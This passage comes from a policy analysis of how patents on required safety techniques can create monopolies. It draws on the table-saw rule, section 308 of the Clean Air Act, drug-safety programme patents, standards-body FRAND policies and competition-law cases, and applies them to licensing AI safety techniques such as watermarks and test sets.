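The CPSC took the monopoly objection seriously but did not fully answer it. In its Federal Register notice (2023), the agency accepted that existing suppliers might hold "significant power" for a time. It expected a three-year lead-in period and a guaranteed market to encourage new inventions, and it pointed to a system from Felder, an Austrian maker, that senses a hand before it touches the blade. Some commenters asked the CPSC to provide an open licence, but the agency replied that it had no authority to license patents or control prices.

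In February 2024, SawStop pledged to dedicate one patent to the public when a rule took effect. In the text of the pledge, published in Industry Today, the company said that opponents had identified this patent as "their key obstacle". Three months later it sued Felder. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and that the lawsuit involved three that the pledge did not cover. The pledge therefore did little to protect rivals, because SawStop could still sue over its other patents. The two commissioners also said that SawStop's chief executive had passed up a chance at a hearing to commit to licensing those patents.

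The rule would have been expensive even without royalties. The CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. Bench saws, which are light and portable and make up about four-fifths of sales, would cost up to $285 to $700 more, and larger saws up to $450 to $1,000 more. Seven of the 23 firms selling table saws in the United States were small. Those that obtained a licence would pay royalties to a competitor, and the CPSC thought any that could not get one would probably leave the market.

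The agency left royalties out of its estimates of manufacturing costs. It could not predict what the royalty would be, and under standard US practice a royalty counts as a transfer from one firm to another rather than a cost to society. A regulator that follows this practice can find large net benefits without estimating what the patent owner will collect. But if the royalty raises prices, fewer people will buy the safer product.

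In August 2025 Feldman, by then the CPSC's acting chair, announced that the agency would drop the rule. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and any new attempt must begin with a new proposal. SawStop's patents were only part of the reason. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* quotes a statement on several abandoned rules that cited unnecessary costs and restricted consumer choice as well as reduced competition. The Power Tool Institute also disputed the injury figures and cited a review that found the rule would do more harm than good. The institute's members had a commercial reason to resist, since the CPSC expected the rule to reduce saw sales by 17% to 50%.

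Still, fear of a monopoly helped to block the federal mandate, and the theory of holdup tends to miss the harm this can do. Nobody paid SawStop a royalty under a federal rule, but if the CPSC's estimate of the benefits was even half right, the public lost more than $600m a year in net benefits without one. A binding promise to license the whole portfolio on fair terms would have removed one of the strongest objections to the rule.

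### Section 308 of the Clean Air Act

The CPSC lacked a power that Congress had given to enforcers of air-pollution law. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act lets a federal court order a patent owner to license a technique that another firm needs to comply. Lawmakers could also consider this kind of compulsory licence for AI rules.

The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7608*, sets several conditions. The patent must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements on new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants or new motor vehicles. It must be in use, or intended for public or commercial use, and "not otherwise reasonably available". There must be no reasonable alternative method. The lack of a licence must also threaten to lessen competition substantially or tend to create a monopoly.

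The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the procedure in its rules, the eCFR's *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994). A firm must first make reasonable efforts to get a licence from the patent owner. It then petitions the EPA, attaching the patent, the terms each side has offered and a draft licence. The EPA may apply to the Attorney General if it finds that the firm meets every condition, and the Attorney General may then certify the case to a district court. The court holds a hearing and can order a licence on reasonable terms, according to the statute at PocketLaw. The EPA can also start the process without a petition.

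The resulting licence is non-exclusive, applies only in the United States, covers only what the firm needs for compliance, and must end if that need disappears. The owner receives "adequate remuneration that takes into account the economic value of the license".

That last phrase doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how to measure the economic value of the licence. In the earlier worked example, a technique was worth $0.2m a year more than its best rival, but a developer that could not legally sell without it would pay up to $10m. Either figure could count as the economic value. If a court chose the higher one, the owner would get most of what it could have extracted by refusing, and the developer would gain little from the power beyond guaranteed access.

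There appears to be no public record of a court ordering a licence under section 308. The power may still have an effect, since an owner that knows about it may agree to license before anyone files a petition, and such deals leave little trace. But the procedure is slow and demanding enough that firms might not bother. Two federal officials and a judge must agree, and each application can cover only one patent, so a firm might have to repeat the process dozens of times to license a portfolio like SawStop's.

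Section 308 would not have helped the refiners in California either, because they were trying to comply with a state fuel rule and the section covers only the three federal requirements it lists. A compulsory licence has to be drafted alongside each mandate that might need it.

### Patents on required drug-safety programmes

In the petrol and saw cases, patents covered products that would meet a rule. A dispute over a narcolepsy drug involved a patent on the safety procedure itself, which makes it the closest match to owning an AI safety procedure.

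The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the maker of a risky drug to run a safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Jazz Pharmaceuticals sells Xyrem, a heavily sedating drug whose active ingredient is a form of GHB, which people sometimes misuse. Xyrem's safety programme originally allowed only one pharmacy to distribute the drug, according to JD Supra. Jazz patented a computer system for running this kind of distribution. It listed the patent in 2014 in the Orange Book, the FDA's register of patents on approved drugs, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

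A listing is valuable because a competitor whose application refers to the listed drug has to address the patent before getting approval. If the patent owner sues promptly, the FDA may have to wait up to thirty months before approving the competitor's drug. The owner can profit from this delay without licensing the patent, because it keeps sales the competitor would have taken.

Avadel, a smaller company, applied to sell its own GHB-based drug. Jazz sued it over seven patents, only one of which, the distribution patent, was listed in the Orange Book, according to IP Update. Avadel asked the court to order Jazz to remove the listing. The court did so, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, upheld the order on 24 February 2023. The appeals court reasoned that the Orange Book is for patents on drugs and methods of using them, and that Jazz's patent claimed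 neither, according to Mintz's *Federal Circuit Affirms Delisting of REMS System Patent from FDA Orange Book* (2023).

The ruling helped Avadel by removing the patent from the register, but it did not invalidate the patent, so Jazz could still sue for infringement. The ruling also depended on how Jazz had written its claims. The court held that claims to computer memories and a data processor describe a system, so *Jazz v. Avadel* offers little guidance on patents that claim the same safety procedure as a series of steps. The court noted that the FDA had not definitively decided whether patents on safety programmes belong in the register, according to *Fed Circ Won't Let Jazz Keep System Patent In Orange Book*.

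Avadel also argued that the listing broke a federal law that forbids drug companies to use elements of a required safety programme to block or delay a competitor's application. The court did not rule on this argument because it had already decided the case on other grounds, according to Locke Lord (2023). A clear ruling on it would have been more useful to other industries, because the law deals directly with the risk that a company will use its own safety duty to block competitors.

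The AI equivalent might be a patent on a system for checking who may use a model with dangerous biological abilities. If a regulator approved the first developer's system and expected later developers to control access just as tightly, copying it would be the simplest way to comply, but the first developer could object.

### How the cases compare

The table applies the four conditions for a chokepoint to each case. Section 308 is a remedy, so its row describes any patent that qualifies for a licence under it.

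| Case | Must firms use it? | No workable substitute? | Can one owner withhold it? | No binding limit on terms? | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unocal | Yes | Largely, according to the FTC | Yes, through patents | Yes, until 2005 | Probably, for about a decade |
| SawStop | No, the rule never took effect | Disputed | Yes, through patents | Yes, the pledge covered one patent | No, but a likely one under the rule |
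| Section 308 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a court can set terms | No, if a firm can get an order |
| Jazz | A safety programme, yes; Jazz's system, unclear | Unclear, other designs may satisfy the FDA | Yes, through a patent | Partly, the law bars some blocking | Unproven |

Only Unocal collected substantial royalties from a technique that a rule had made hard to avoid. That rule specified what petrol had to contain, which gave refiners less choice in how to comply than the CPSC planned to give saw makers. But the saw case suggests that a performance requirement is weaker protection than it looks when one company has patented most of the ways to meet it.

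Much of what Unocal did would work just as well in software. AI regulators also depend on companies for research, and a company can recommend a technique while its patent application is pending. Patent offices now publish most applications after eighteen months, which would have exposed Unocal's sooner. But experts can write a code of practice in less than eighteen months, and an applicant can still amend its pending claims to match a published rule, as long as the original application supports the amended claims.

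Switching costs are likely to be lower for AI developers. Refiners had to rebuild plants, and the CPSC estimated that redesigning a saw would take one to three years and cost $100,000 to $700,000 per model. A developer can often replace a filter or a watermark much faster, although a regulator may take months to accept the replacement. The table-saw proceeding lasted 22 years, longer than the normal life of a patent, and some of SawStop's early patents expired before it ended. AI techniques go out of date quickly, so few safety techniques are likely to stay important for that long.

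The biggest difference is that all four cases concern patents. The refiners could keep selling petrol while they fought Unocal in court, but a developer could not do the same if a rival controlled the technique through secrecy or keys. Section 308 applies only to patents, so a law modelled on it would not help the developer either.

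## How have ETSI, IEEE and other standards bodies restrained patent owners?

Neither Unocal nor SawStop had promised to license its patents before regulators drafted rules that covered the patented technology. Standards bodies try to get that promise while they are still choosing a technique and can pick a rival one if the owner refuses. Pocknell and Djavaherian, in *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy*, trace the practice to 1932, when the US body now called ANSI decided that patented designs should generally stay out of standards unless the owner granted rights that would "avoid monopolistic tendencies". In 1959 ANSI replaced this case-by-case test with a general requirement to license on reasonable terms. It borrowed the idea from US courts, which had ordered companies that used patents to stifle competition to grant such licences.

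### How ETSI arrived at its policy

ETSI's rules grew out of a dispute over GSM, the European digital mobile phone system designed in the 1980s. The GSM specifications ran to 10,000 pages, and *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (Iversen, 2001) points out that a more detailed standard is more likely to overlap with somebody's patent. GSM was also mandatory for firms selling in the EU's mobile market. Planners saw the danger by 1987, when a report quoted by Pocknell and Djavaherian warned that a standard could give one supplier a "windfall" monopoly, a greater concern if the standard was compulsory. A second report in 1988 warned that small firms would lose out to multinationals unless every company made the same licensing promise.

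The telephone operators first tried to solve the problem with their buying power. Under an agreement signed in 1987, they wanted equipment suppliers to license essential patents free of charge within Europe and on FRAND terms elsewhere. Motorola refused. It claimed to own between two dozen and 30 essential patents, three times as many as its nearest rival, and it had little European business to lose. It also accused the operators, who together bought all the network equipment, of dictating terms like a cartel. The operators never got their free licences, but Iversen reports that royalties did not become prohibitive and that GSM spread to many countries. This is reassuring about the price, but it doesn't show whether small manufacturers got licences as easily as large ones with patents to trade.

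ETSI was founded in 1988 and took over the GSM work. It then spent several years trying to make licensing a condition of membership. ETSI's draft *Intellectual Property Policy and Procedures* (1991) would have required members to license any essential patent on FRAND terms unless they withdrew it within 90 days of ETSI approving the work programme for a standard. Members would also have had to state their maximum royalty on request. If a patent arose during the work on a standard, its owner could not have charged for infringement that occurred before the owner told ETSI about the patent.

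This last rule would have discouraged patent ambushes, but California's refiners would still have owed Unocal, because the jury awarded royalties on petrol sold after the company had announced its patent.

ETSI's members approved a version of the plan in March 1993. *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* (Schindler, 2024) summarises the recollections of Ruud Peters, who sat on ETSI's patent committee for Philips. The 1993 version gave members 180 days to withdraw a patent, starting when ETSI published a work programme that might describe the planned standard in half a page. A member that missed the deadline had to license the patent, even if it had not helped write the standard. The policy also capped total royalties and sent disputes to binding arbitration.

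Motorola, Philips, AT&T and Apple objected, and a US trade association complained to the European Commission that ETSI was imposing compulsory licences. Some objections were reasonable. A company with thousands of patents could hardly tell from half a page which ones a future standard would need. The Commission also doubted whether the policy was legal. ETSI never put the policy into practice, and in November 1994 it adopted a much simpler one, in which members disclose patents and ETSI asks the owners for a FRAND promise.

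People still disagree about the purpose of ETSI's 1994 policy. Pocknell and Djavaherian, both patent licensing lawyers, argue that its drafters wanted to prevent abuse of market power and meant licences to be available to anyone implementing a standard. Peters says the aim was to stop a missing licence from blocking a standard, and that members were thinking only of finished devices. Both sides have a professional interest in the answer, and Schindler was writing for Sisvel, a patent licensing firm. On its web page *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)*, ETSI takes no position on how to interpret the policy.

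If Peters is right, the owner of a watermarking patent could refuse to license a company that sells watermarking software to small developers. Each developer would then have to negotiate its own license with the owner.

### What the ETSI promise binds, and what happens without one

The policy remains part of ETSI's rules, which ETSI (2026) most recently reissued. ETSI (2022) asks members to make "reasonable endeavours" to disclose essential patents in good time, especially in their own technical proposals, but doesn't require them to search for such patents. When ETSI learns of an essential patent, its director-general asks the owner to promise in writing within three months that it will grant licences on FRAND terms.

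The promise is irrevocable. It covers related patents in the same family unless the owner excludes them in writing, and it binds anyone who later buys the patent. The owner may require licensees to offer their own essential patents in return. This condition suits deals between large companies that both hold patents. A small developer with no patents will usually have to pay in cash.

Fröhlich (2007), then ETSI's legal director, told a symposium in Beijing that a patent owner is free to give or refuse the promise. If the owner refuses, ETSI's response depends on whether it has published the standard.

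Before publication, ETSI looks for a workable alternative that avoids the patent. If there isn't one, work on the standard must stop while ETSI presses the owner to reconsider. An owner that hopes to profit from adoption therefore has a strong reason to cooperate.

After a standard is published, ETSI has much less power. It can ask the owner again for a licence, and its members can vote to rewrite the standard so that it no longer requires the patent. But decisions on implementing the policy need 71% of the weighted votes, so a large minority could block the change. If the vote and mediation both fail, ETSI must ask the Commission what to do, and one option is to stop recognising the standard. Firms that had adopted a harmonised standard would then lose the presumption of conformity, which could hurt them. Under the policy, ETSI should consider these firms' investments, which is sensible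 but makes a widely used standard harder to abandon.

The definition of "essential" leaves another gap, because performance requirements can make developers dependent on a patent that the FRAND promise doesn't cover. A patent is essential only if, "on technical (but not commercial) grounds", firms cannot comply with the standard without infringing it. Suppose a standard requires a watermark to survive cropping, and the only two ways to achieve this are a patented method and a free one that doubles the cost of generating each image. The patent isn't essential, because the free method technically works, so a FRAND promise limited to essential patents would not cover it. If both methods were patented, both patents would count as essential.

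### Why nobody checks the declared patents

ETSI publishes patent declarations in a database but doesn't verify that the patents are essential. It advises firms to contact the patent owner before making a licensing decision. According to *Comments on the Joint ITA-NIST-USPTO Collaboration Initiative Regarding Standards*, a submission from the Washington think tank ITIF, no government agency has the authority or competence to assess essentiality. Courts assess it in individual disputes.

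Checking patents takes legal and technical work, because someone has to compare each patent claim with the standard, and both may change while the committee is still drafting. But a report published by 3GPP (2004), the partnership that develops mobile standards, described the main task of the engineers on the committee as finding the best technical solution. Undisclosed patents were a problem for them only if FRAND licences were unavailable.

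If a proper check cost $5,000 per patent, checking the 25,000 patents declared for 5G would cost $125m, but checking 20 patents declared for an AI watermarking standard would cost only $100,000. That seems a small price for a technique that an entire industry may have to use. ETSI's policy already allows a similar step, since the Commission can ask ETSI to arrange a patent search for a proposed standard and look into likely licence terms, provided the Commission pays the reasonable costs.

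### IEEE tries to define a reasonable price

The ETSI promise leaves the price to negotiation, but IEEE has tried to narrow the range.

In 2007 the IEEE began letting patent owners state their maximum royalty before a working group chose a technique, so engineers could weigh a slightly better technique against a much cheaper one. The US Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge the policy. But disclosure was optional, and few owners named a price, since an owner gains little by committing to a maximum while its rivals stay silent.

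IEEE went much further in 2015. Its new rules defined a reasonable rate as one that excludes any value a patent gains from being in the standard, according to law professor Manveen Singh in *The Impact of the Patent System on Markets for Technology* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2023). In the earlier worked example, this definition suggests a royalty based on the technique's $0.2m advantage over its best rival, not the $10m at stake under a legal bar. An owner might still argue that the extra value came from the law rather than the standard. IEEE had little reason to consider that question for Wi-Fi.

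The 2015 rules also recommended basing royalties on the smallest saleable product that uses the patent. For Wi-Fi, this usually means a chip rather than a phone. A 1% royalty on a $5 chip is five cents, while the same rate on a $500 phone is $5. Negotiators could raise the percentage to reach the same amount, but patent owners expected the recommendation to cost them money. They argued that a patented feature can add value to the whole device. An AI developer could face the same argument over whether to base a watermark royalty on the price of the watermarking software or on revenue from the entire image generator.

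An owner that had made the IEEE promise could not seek an injunction unless the user refused to take part in a court case or arbitration, or to comply with the result, including a first appeal. This weakened the threat of an injunction, which drives up royalties in Lemley and Shapiro's model. Patent owners replied that the rule would encourage holdout.

The Justice Department reviewed IEEE's rules before they took effect and sent a favourable letter in 2015. In September 2020, under different leadership, the department complained in a second letter that people had wrongly cited the first as an endorsement. It described the rules as favouring users and warned that they might be discouraging participation and "possibly chilling innovation". In April 2021, after another change of government, it reclassified the 2020 letter as "advocacy".

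IEEE had already started a review by then, and in September 2022 it announced revised rules, effective 1 January 2023. A reasonable rate still excludes value created by the standard. Royalties may now be based on the smallest saleable product or "another appropriate value level", which could be the whole device. Patent owners can seek an injunction against a user who won't negotiate in good faith. The Fair Standards Alliance, an industry group, complained that IEEE had given in to a minority with specific business interests.

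### What happened to Wi-Fi after 2015

Qualcomm, Nokia, Ericsson, InterDigital and Huawei all declined to license under the 2015 rules. Singh counted the letters in which patent owners told IEEE whether they would license their Wi-Fi patents:

| Year | Letters | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 0 |
| 2012 | 53 | 1 |
| 2013 | 107 | 0 |
| 2014 | 67 | 0 |
| 2015 | 138 | 0 |
| 2016 | 33 | 8 |
| 2017 | 24 | 10 |

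The average number of letters fell from about 76 a year in 2011–2014 to fewer than 29 in 2016–2017, a drop of 62%. A comparison with 2015 alone would exaggerate the decline, since some owners may have hurried to file before the new rules applied. Kirti Gupta and Georgios Effraimidis, whose study Singh cites, found that letters offering a licence fell by 91%. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, one of the companies that refused.

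According to the Justice Department's 2020 letter, 77% of all Wi-Fi letters between January 2016 and June 2019 were refusals. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where about a third of the letters in 2016 and 2017 were refusals. The two counts probably define a letter differently. Both show refusals rising from almost none to a substantial share, and the timing makes the 2015 rules the obvious cause.

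It is much less clear whether this harmed Wi-Fi. Owners who refused to license under the 2015 rules were not necessarily refusing to license at all, and IEEE later let owners offer its older terms for projects that had begun before the change. Gupta and Effraimidis found that the number of new projects in IEEE's 802 family, which includes Wi-Fi and wired networking, fell from an average of 16.7 a year to 16. A difference that small could easily be chance, though Singh treats the 4.2% decline as a sign of damage. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, began certifying products for the next generation, Wi-Fi 6, in September 2019, while the 2015 rules were in force.

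ANSI, which approves US national standards, declined to approve a couple of Wi-Fi amendments, and patent owners took longer to state their licensing intentions, but engineers evidently kept working. The harm to users may have been more serious, because some important patents ended up with no licensing promise under the current rules. A stricter promise protects users better against the owners who make it, but fewer owners will make it. A body writing an AI safety standard would face the same trade-off unless it was willing to leave out the techniques of owners who refused.

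### Free licences, and China's rule for mandatory standards

W3C, which writes standards for the web, asks more of patent owners than IEEE did and still attracts participants. Companies that join a working group agree to license their essential patents royalty-free to anyone implementing the finished standard. A participant can exclude a particular patent but must do so by a deadline, normally 150 days after the first public draft. W3C then convenes a group to decide whether to design around the patent, change the plan or stop the work.

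Some standards officials interviewed for Managing IP's *Standards bodies reveal IPR policy considerations* argued that removing royalties is the best way to encourage contributions. This is more plausible for the web, where most participants earn money from products and services, than for mobile phones, where licensing pays for some companies' research. Large AI developers resemble web companies more closely, since they mainly sell access to models. A specialist firm whose only product is a watermark would have more to lose from royalty-free licensing.

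ISO, IEC and ITU share a looser policy. A patent owner can offer to license free of charge, offer to license on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse both. If it refuses both, the standard must not include anything that depends on the patent. The policy published by ITU says that the technical experts who write the standards may know little about patents, and it describes the standards as non-binding. A firm that dislikes the royalty can therefore choose not to follow the standard, but it loses much of that freedom if a law later relies on the standard.

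Under Chinese rules in force since January 2014, mandatory national standards should generally not involve patents. If a patent is unavoidable and its owner refuses to license it free or on FRAND terms, the standards administration, the patent office and other relevant departments negotiate with the owner. Before approving a mandatory standard, the authorities must publish the draft and the known patents. The rules resemble ANSI's 1932 policy and cover GB 45438-2025, China's AI labelling standard.

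Unlike the common ISO, IEC and ITU policy, the Chinese approach takes into account that users of a mandatory standard have no choice. But the word "generally" allows exceptions, and the negotiation may not produce a result. ITIF argues that China uses patent rules and its courts to reduce what foreign patent owners can earn. A foreign company might therefore see the state's role in such a negotiation as a threat, even if Chinese developers see it as protection.

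### What the promises leave out

None of these policies can force an outsider to make a licensing promise. ETSI can ask a company that isn't a member for a licence, but if the company ignores the request, ETSI can only change the standard, stop work on it or seek help from others. This matters for AI because a patent on a safety technique may belong to a university or a small start-up that never joined the committee. Members have more obligations, but they only have to disclose what they find with reasonable effort, and a large company's engineers may not know what its patent department has filed.

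The bigger gap is techniques that an owner controls without a patent. ETSI's policy covers copyright as well as patents, but expressly excludes trade secrets and confidential information. An owner could therefore promise FRAND licences for every patent on a required watermark and still charge any price for access to the only detector.

Safety tests raise a similar problem. A promise to license the copyright in a set of test questions lets developers copy the questions they have, but it doesn't oblige the owner to hand over questions it has kept secret. Printing those questions in the standard would spoil the test.

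One useful ETSI protection is that firms generally do not have to use the software included in a standard to comply with it. A similar rule for AI would let a developer run its own version of a detector or test. But the developer would still need enough information to build one, and ETSI's rule doesn't require the owner to reveal a key or keep a hosted service running.

### Which rules cover AI standards today

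Most of the bodies writing AI standards allow owners to charge royalties. CEN-CENELEC follows the same three-choice approach as ISO and IEC.

| Body | AI work | Patent policy | Can owners charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC | Standards for the AI Act | Own guide, based on the common ISO, IEC and ITU policy | Yes, on reasonable terms |
| ETSI | Cybersecurity of AI systems | ETSI's FRAND policy | Yes, on FRAND terms |
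| ISO and IEC | AI management, risk and testing | Common policy | Yes, on reasonable terms |
| ITU | Authenticity of AI-generated media | Common policy | Yes, on reasonable terms |
| IEEE | Transparency, bias and other ethical issues | IEEE's rules as revised in 2023 | Yes, at a reasonable rate |
| China's national standards bodies | Mandatory labels for AI-generated content | 2014 rules on patents in national standards | Only if a patent is unavoidable |

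C2PA, the industry coalition behind the main specification for signed metadata, works outside these bodies and uses royalty-free terms.

The timing of a licensing promise matters as much as its wording. In 1990 the Commission advised standards bodies to settle fair licensing conditions before sending drafts out for public comment. That advice matters more now that CEN-CENELEC may skip the final vote on an AI standard. None of the policies in the table applies to the EU's marking code, because no standards body wrote it.

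## When does competition law step in?

A licensing promise binds only the owner that made it, but competition law also covers owners that promised nothing. The law does not outlaw monopoly itself. Under US antitrust law, a company may hold a monopoly and charge a monopoly price as long as it did not gain or keep the monopoly by improper means. EU law goes further. Article 102 of the EU treaties forbids a dominant company from abusing its market position, and lists unfair prices as one form of abuse.

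### Hiding a patent

In 1992 Dell's representative at VESA, a standards body for computer graphics, certified in writing that they knew of no Dell patent that a proposed standard would infringe. Dell had received a relevant patent the year before. Manufacturers put the design into more than 1.4 million computers within eight months, and Dell then told some of them that they were infringing. In 1996 Dell settled with the FTC by agreeing not to enforce the patent against firms using the standard.

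Rambus, which designs memory-chip technology and earns its money by licensing it, fought the FTC's charges. It belonged to JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, until 1996. According to the FTC, Rambus used what it learned there to shape undisclosed patent applications, then demanded royalties once chipmakers had adopted the standards. In 2006 the FTC found that Rambus had unlawfully acquired monopoly power. The next year it capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25% for one generation of chips and 0.5% for the next, with both falling to zero after three years.

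The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit overturned the decision in 2008. The FTC had concluded that if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would either have chosen another technology or demanded a licensing promise first, but the FTC could not say which. The court held that Rambus's silence harmed competition only if it kept JEDEC from choosing another technology. If JEDEC would instead have demanded a licensing promise, Rambus would have held the same monopoly and charged less, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1998 that a lawful monopolist does not break antitrust law just by using deception to raise its prices. The judges also doubted that JEDEC's rules clearly required disclosure.

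Under this reasoning, the owner of an indispensable safety technique risks less by hiding its patent than the owner of a replaceable one. If only one watermark works well, for example, a standards body would probably have chosen it even after full disclosure. Unocal similarly argued that California would have regulated the same property of petrol anyway.

In Europe, the case ended with a cap on royalties. In December 2009 the European Commission made Rambus's commitments legally binding for five years. Rambus would charge nothing for the two chip standards that JEDEC adopted while it was a member, and no more than 1.5% for later generations, compared with 3.5% in some of its existing contracts.

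The facts were much the same, but the European Commission could treat the royalties themselves as the abuse. It provisionally concluded that Rambus was charging more than it could have without the deception. This theory did not require proof that JEDEC would otherwise have picked a rival technology. Rambus also settled, so no European court tested the theory.

### Breaking a promise to license

An owner that makes a false promise is in a weaker legal position than one that stays silent. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), another US appeals court held that an owner can violate antitrust law if it makes an intentionally false FRAND promise, a private standards body relies on that promise when choosing the technology, and the owner then breaks the promise. The ruling let Broadcom's case proceed but did not decide whether Qualcomm had lied. In 2009 Qualcomm agreed to pay Broadcom $891m to end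 their wider dispute.

A breach-of-contract claim is easier to prove, because the user of a patent has to show only that the owner made a promise and broke it, not that the owner meant to break it from the start. Motorola had promised standards bodies that it would license its Wi-Fi and video-compression patents on reasonable terms. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each finished product for each set of patents. Microsoft sued, and in 2013 a federal judge set a rate for the Xbox console of 3.471 cents for the Wi-Fi patents and 0.555 cents for the video patents. On a $200 console, Motorola's Wi-Fi demand would come to $4.50, about 130 times the court's rate. A jury awarded Microsoft $14.5m for breach of contract, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

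European authorities concentrated on injunctions. In April 2014 the Commission decided that Motorola had abused its dominance by enforcing a German injunction against Apple, which had already agreed to let a court set the royalty. It imposed no fine because the law had been unclear. The same day, it accepted Samsung's commitment not to seek injunctions for five years over its phone and tablet SEPs against companies that agreed to a set procedure for settling licensing terms.

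The EU's Court of Justice laid down a general procedure in *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015):

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a FRAND licence.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer that gives the royalty and explains how it calculated the figure.
4. The user responds promptly, and if it rejects the offer, it makes a FRAND counter-offer.
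5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security, such as a bank guarantee, for what it may owe.

An owner that seeks an injunction without doing its part may be abusing its dominance. A user that stalls loses this defence.

National courts disagree about how strictly to apply the steps. In *FRAND Objection III* (2026), the German Federal Court of Justice upheld an injunction against the phone maker HMD, which had put up €10,000 in security and later added $1m. The lower court had said that security should normally match the patent owner's latest offer, including the worldwide fee if the offer was for a worldwide licence. It had not examined whether that offer was FRAND. The Commission had argued for taking the steps strictly in order, according to CMS's *The (German) FRAND saga continues*, but the German judges refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The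 law firm Linklaters calls the German approach "patentee-friendly". It seems especially hard on small developers, which may have to set aside the sum they say is excessive.

US antitrust law offers users much less. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the agency challenged Qualcomm's refusal to license rival chipmakers and its policy of selling chips only to phone makers that had also taken a patent licence. A trial judge ruled for the FTC, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed. The court held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals and that any breach of its FRAND promises was a matter for contract or patent law. It distinguished *Broadcom* because the FTC had not shown that Qualcomm deceived a standards body. The FTC also had to prove harm to competition in the chip markets, and any harm that high royalties did to phone makers, who were Qualcomm's customers,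 was not enough.

### What a FRAND promise is worth in 2026

A user that persuades a court to enforce the promise still can't be sure what it will pay. English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence, and under the Court of Appeal's *Optis v Apple* (2025), a user that declines a FRAND licence faces an injunction in the UK. The trial judge set a lump sum of $56.43m plus interest for Optis's mobile patents. The Court of Appeal raised it to $502m, based on $0.15 per device, according to the case summary for the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court set aside both awards on 2 December 2026 and sent the case back to the High Court.

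The trial judge had devised a valuation method that neither side saw until he circulated his draft judgment, according to Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026). The Supreme Court also found the Court of Appeal's approach materially flawed, according to Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026). Optis had sued in 2019, so the price of the patent licence was still unsettled seven years later.

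Courts in different countries can also value the same patents very differently. In spring 2026, English and German judges ruled within days of each other on what Samsung should pay ZTE. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) puts the English figure at $392m and the highest figure the Munich court would accept as FRAND at $798m. The Munich judges assumed, without citing evidence, that royalties for all mobile patents together should be 8% of a phone's price. Galetovic and Haber measured a total of 3.3% for the largest licensors. At the Munich rate, royalties on a $170 phone would total $13.60, and ZTE's 5.7% share would be about $0.77, before discounts and other adjustments.

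The English judge used a licence ZTE had granted Apple as his comparison. He rejected three others, partly because the threat of injunctions had probably pushed up their rates. That finding is direct evidence of holdup, although it concerns only a few deals.

In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed Tesla to proceed with a claim that lower courts had thrown out (*Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others*, 2026). Tesla wanted an English court to decide whether Avanci's fee for a single licence to 5G patents from about 65 owners was too high. Avanci itself had made no FRAND promise, but the owners had, and the court saw nothing in the promise to suggest that it lapses when owners license together. Richter (2026) describes the ruling as the first in which a court outside China has confirmed that it can set a FRAND rate for a global pool. If watermark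 owners ever form a pool, a developer could use the ruling to challenge its price, but only if the owners had made FRAND promises.

An EU regulation proposed in 2023 would have made some of this litigation unnecessary. It would have created a register of SEPs, checked samples of them for essentiality, and required parties to try to agree on FRAND terms before most lawsuits. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it in October, according to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*. Parliament challenged the withdrawal in the Court of Justice, and in November its members voted 334 to 294 to continue the case.

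Parliament argues that the Commission ended the legislative process without adequate reasons and failed to cooperate with the other institutions. A 2015 ruling helps Parliament's case because, as the law firm Marks & Clerk points out, the court held that the Commission must support a withdrawal with "cogent evidence". But ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* predicts no ruling before 2027 and notes that even a victory would leave the proposal stalled among the member states.

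The UK is moving the other way. In October 2026 its government announced guidelines and administrative procedures to make SEP licensing more transparent, and said it would explore a new way of setting rates alongside the courts (Brachmann, 2026, *UK Government to Explore ‘Court-Anchored’ FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases*).

### Refusing to share when no promise exists

An owner that has not promised to grant licences is normally free to refuse one. EU law makes exceptions, which matter most for secret keys and test sets because FRAND promises seldom cover them.

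The first exception came in a case about television listings. Irish and British broadcasters refused to let a publisher called Magill print their schedules together in one weekly guide, although none of them offered such a guide. In 1995 the Court of Justice ruled that this was an abuse. The schedules were indispensable to a new product that the public wanted, the refusal shut out all competition in TV guides, and the broadcasters had no good justification.

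The map in *IMS Health* (2004) is closer to an AI evaluation suite. IMS sold German drug-sales data arranged in a map of 1,860 areas. Drug companies had helped design the map and then built their own systems around it. When competitors wanted to use it, the Court of Justice said that a national court should consider how far customers had helped develop the map and what switching would cost them. But the competitors also had to show that they planned a new product rather than a copy of what IMS already sold. A small lab that wants to use a rival's test questions to produce the same safety score might fail that condition.

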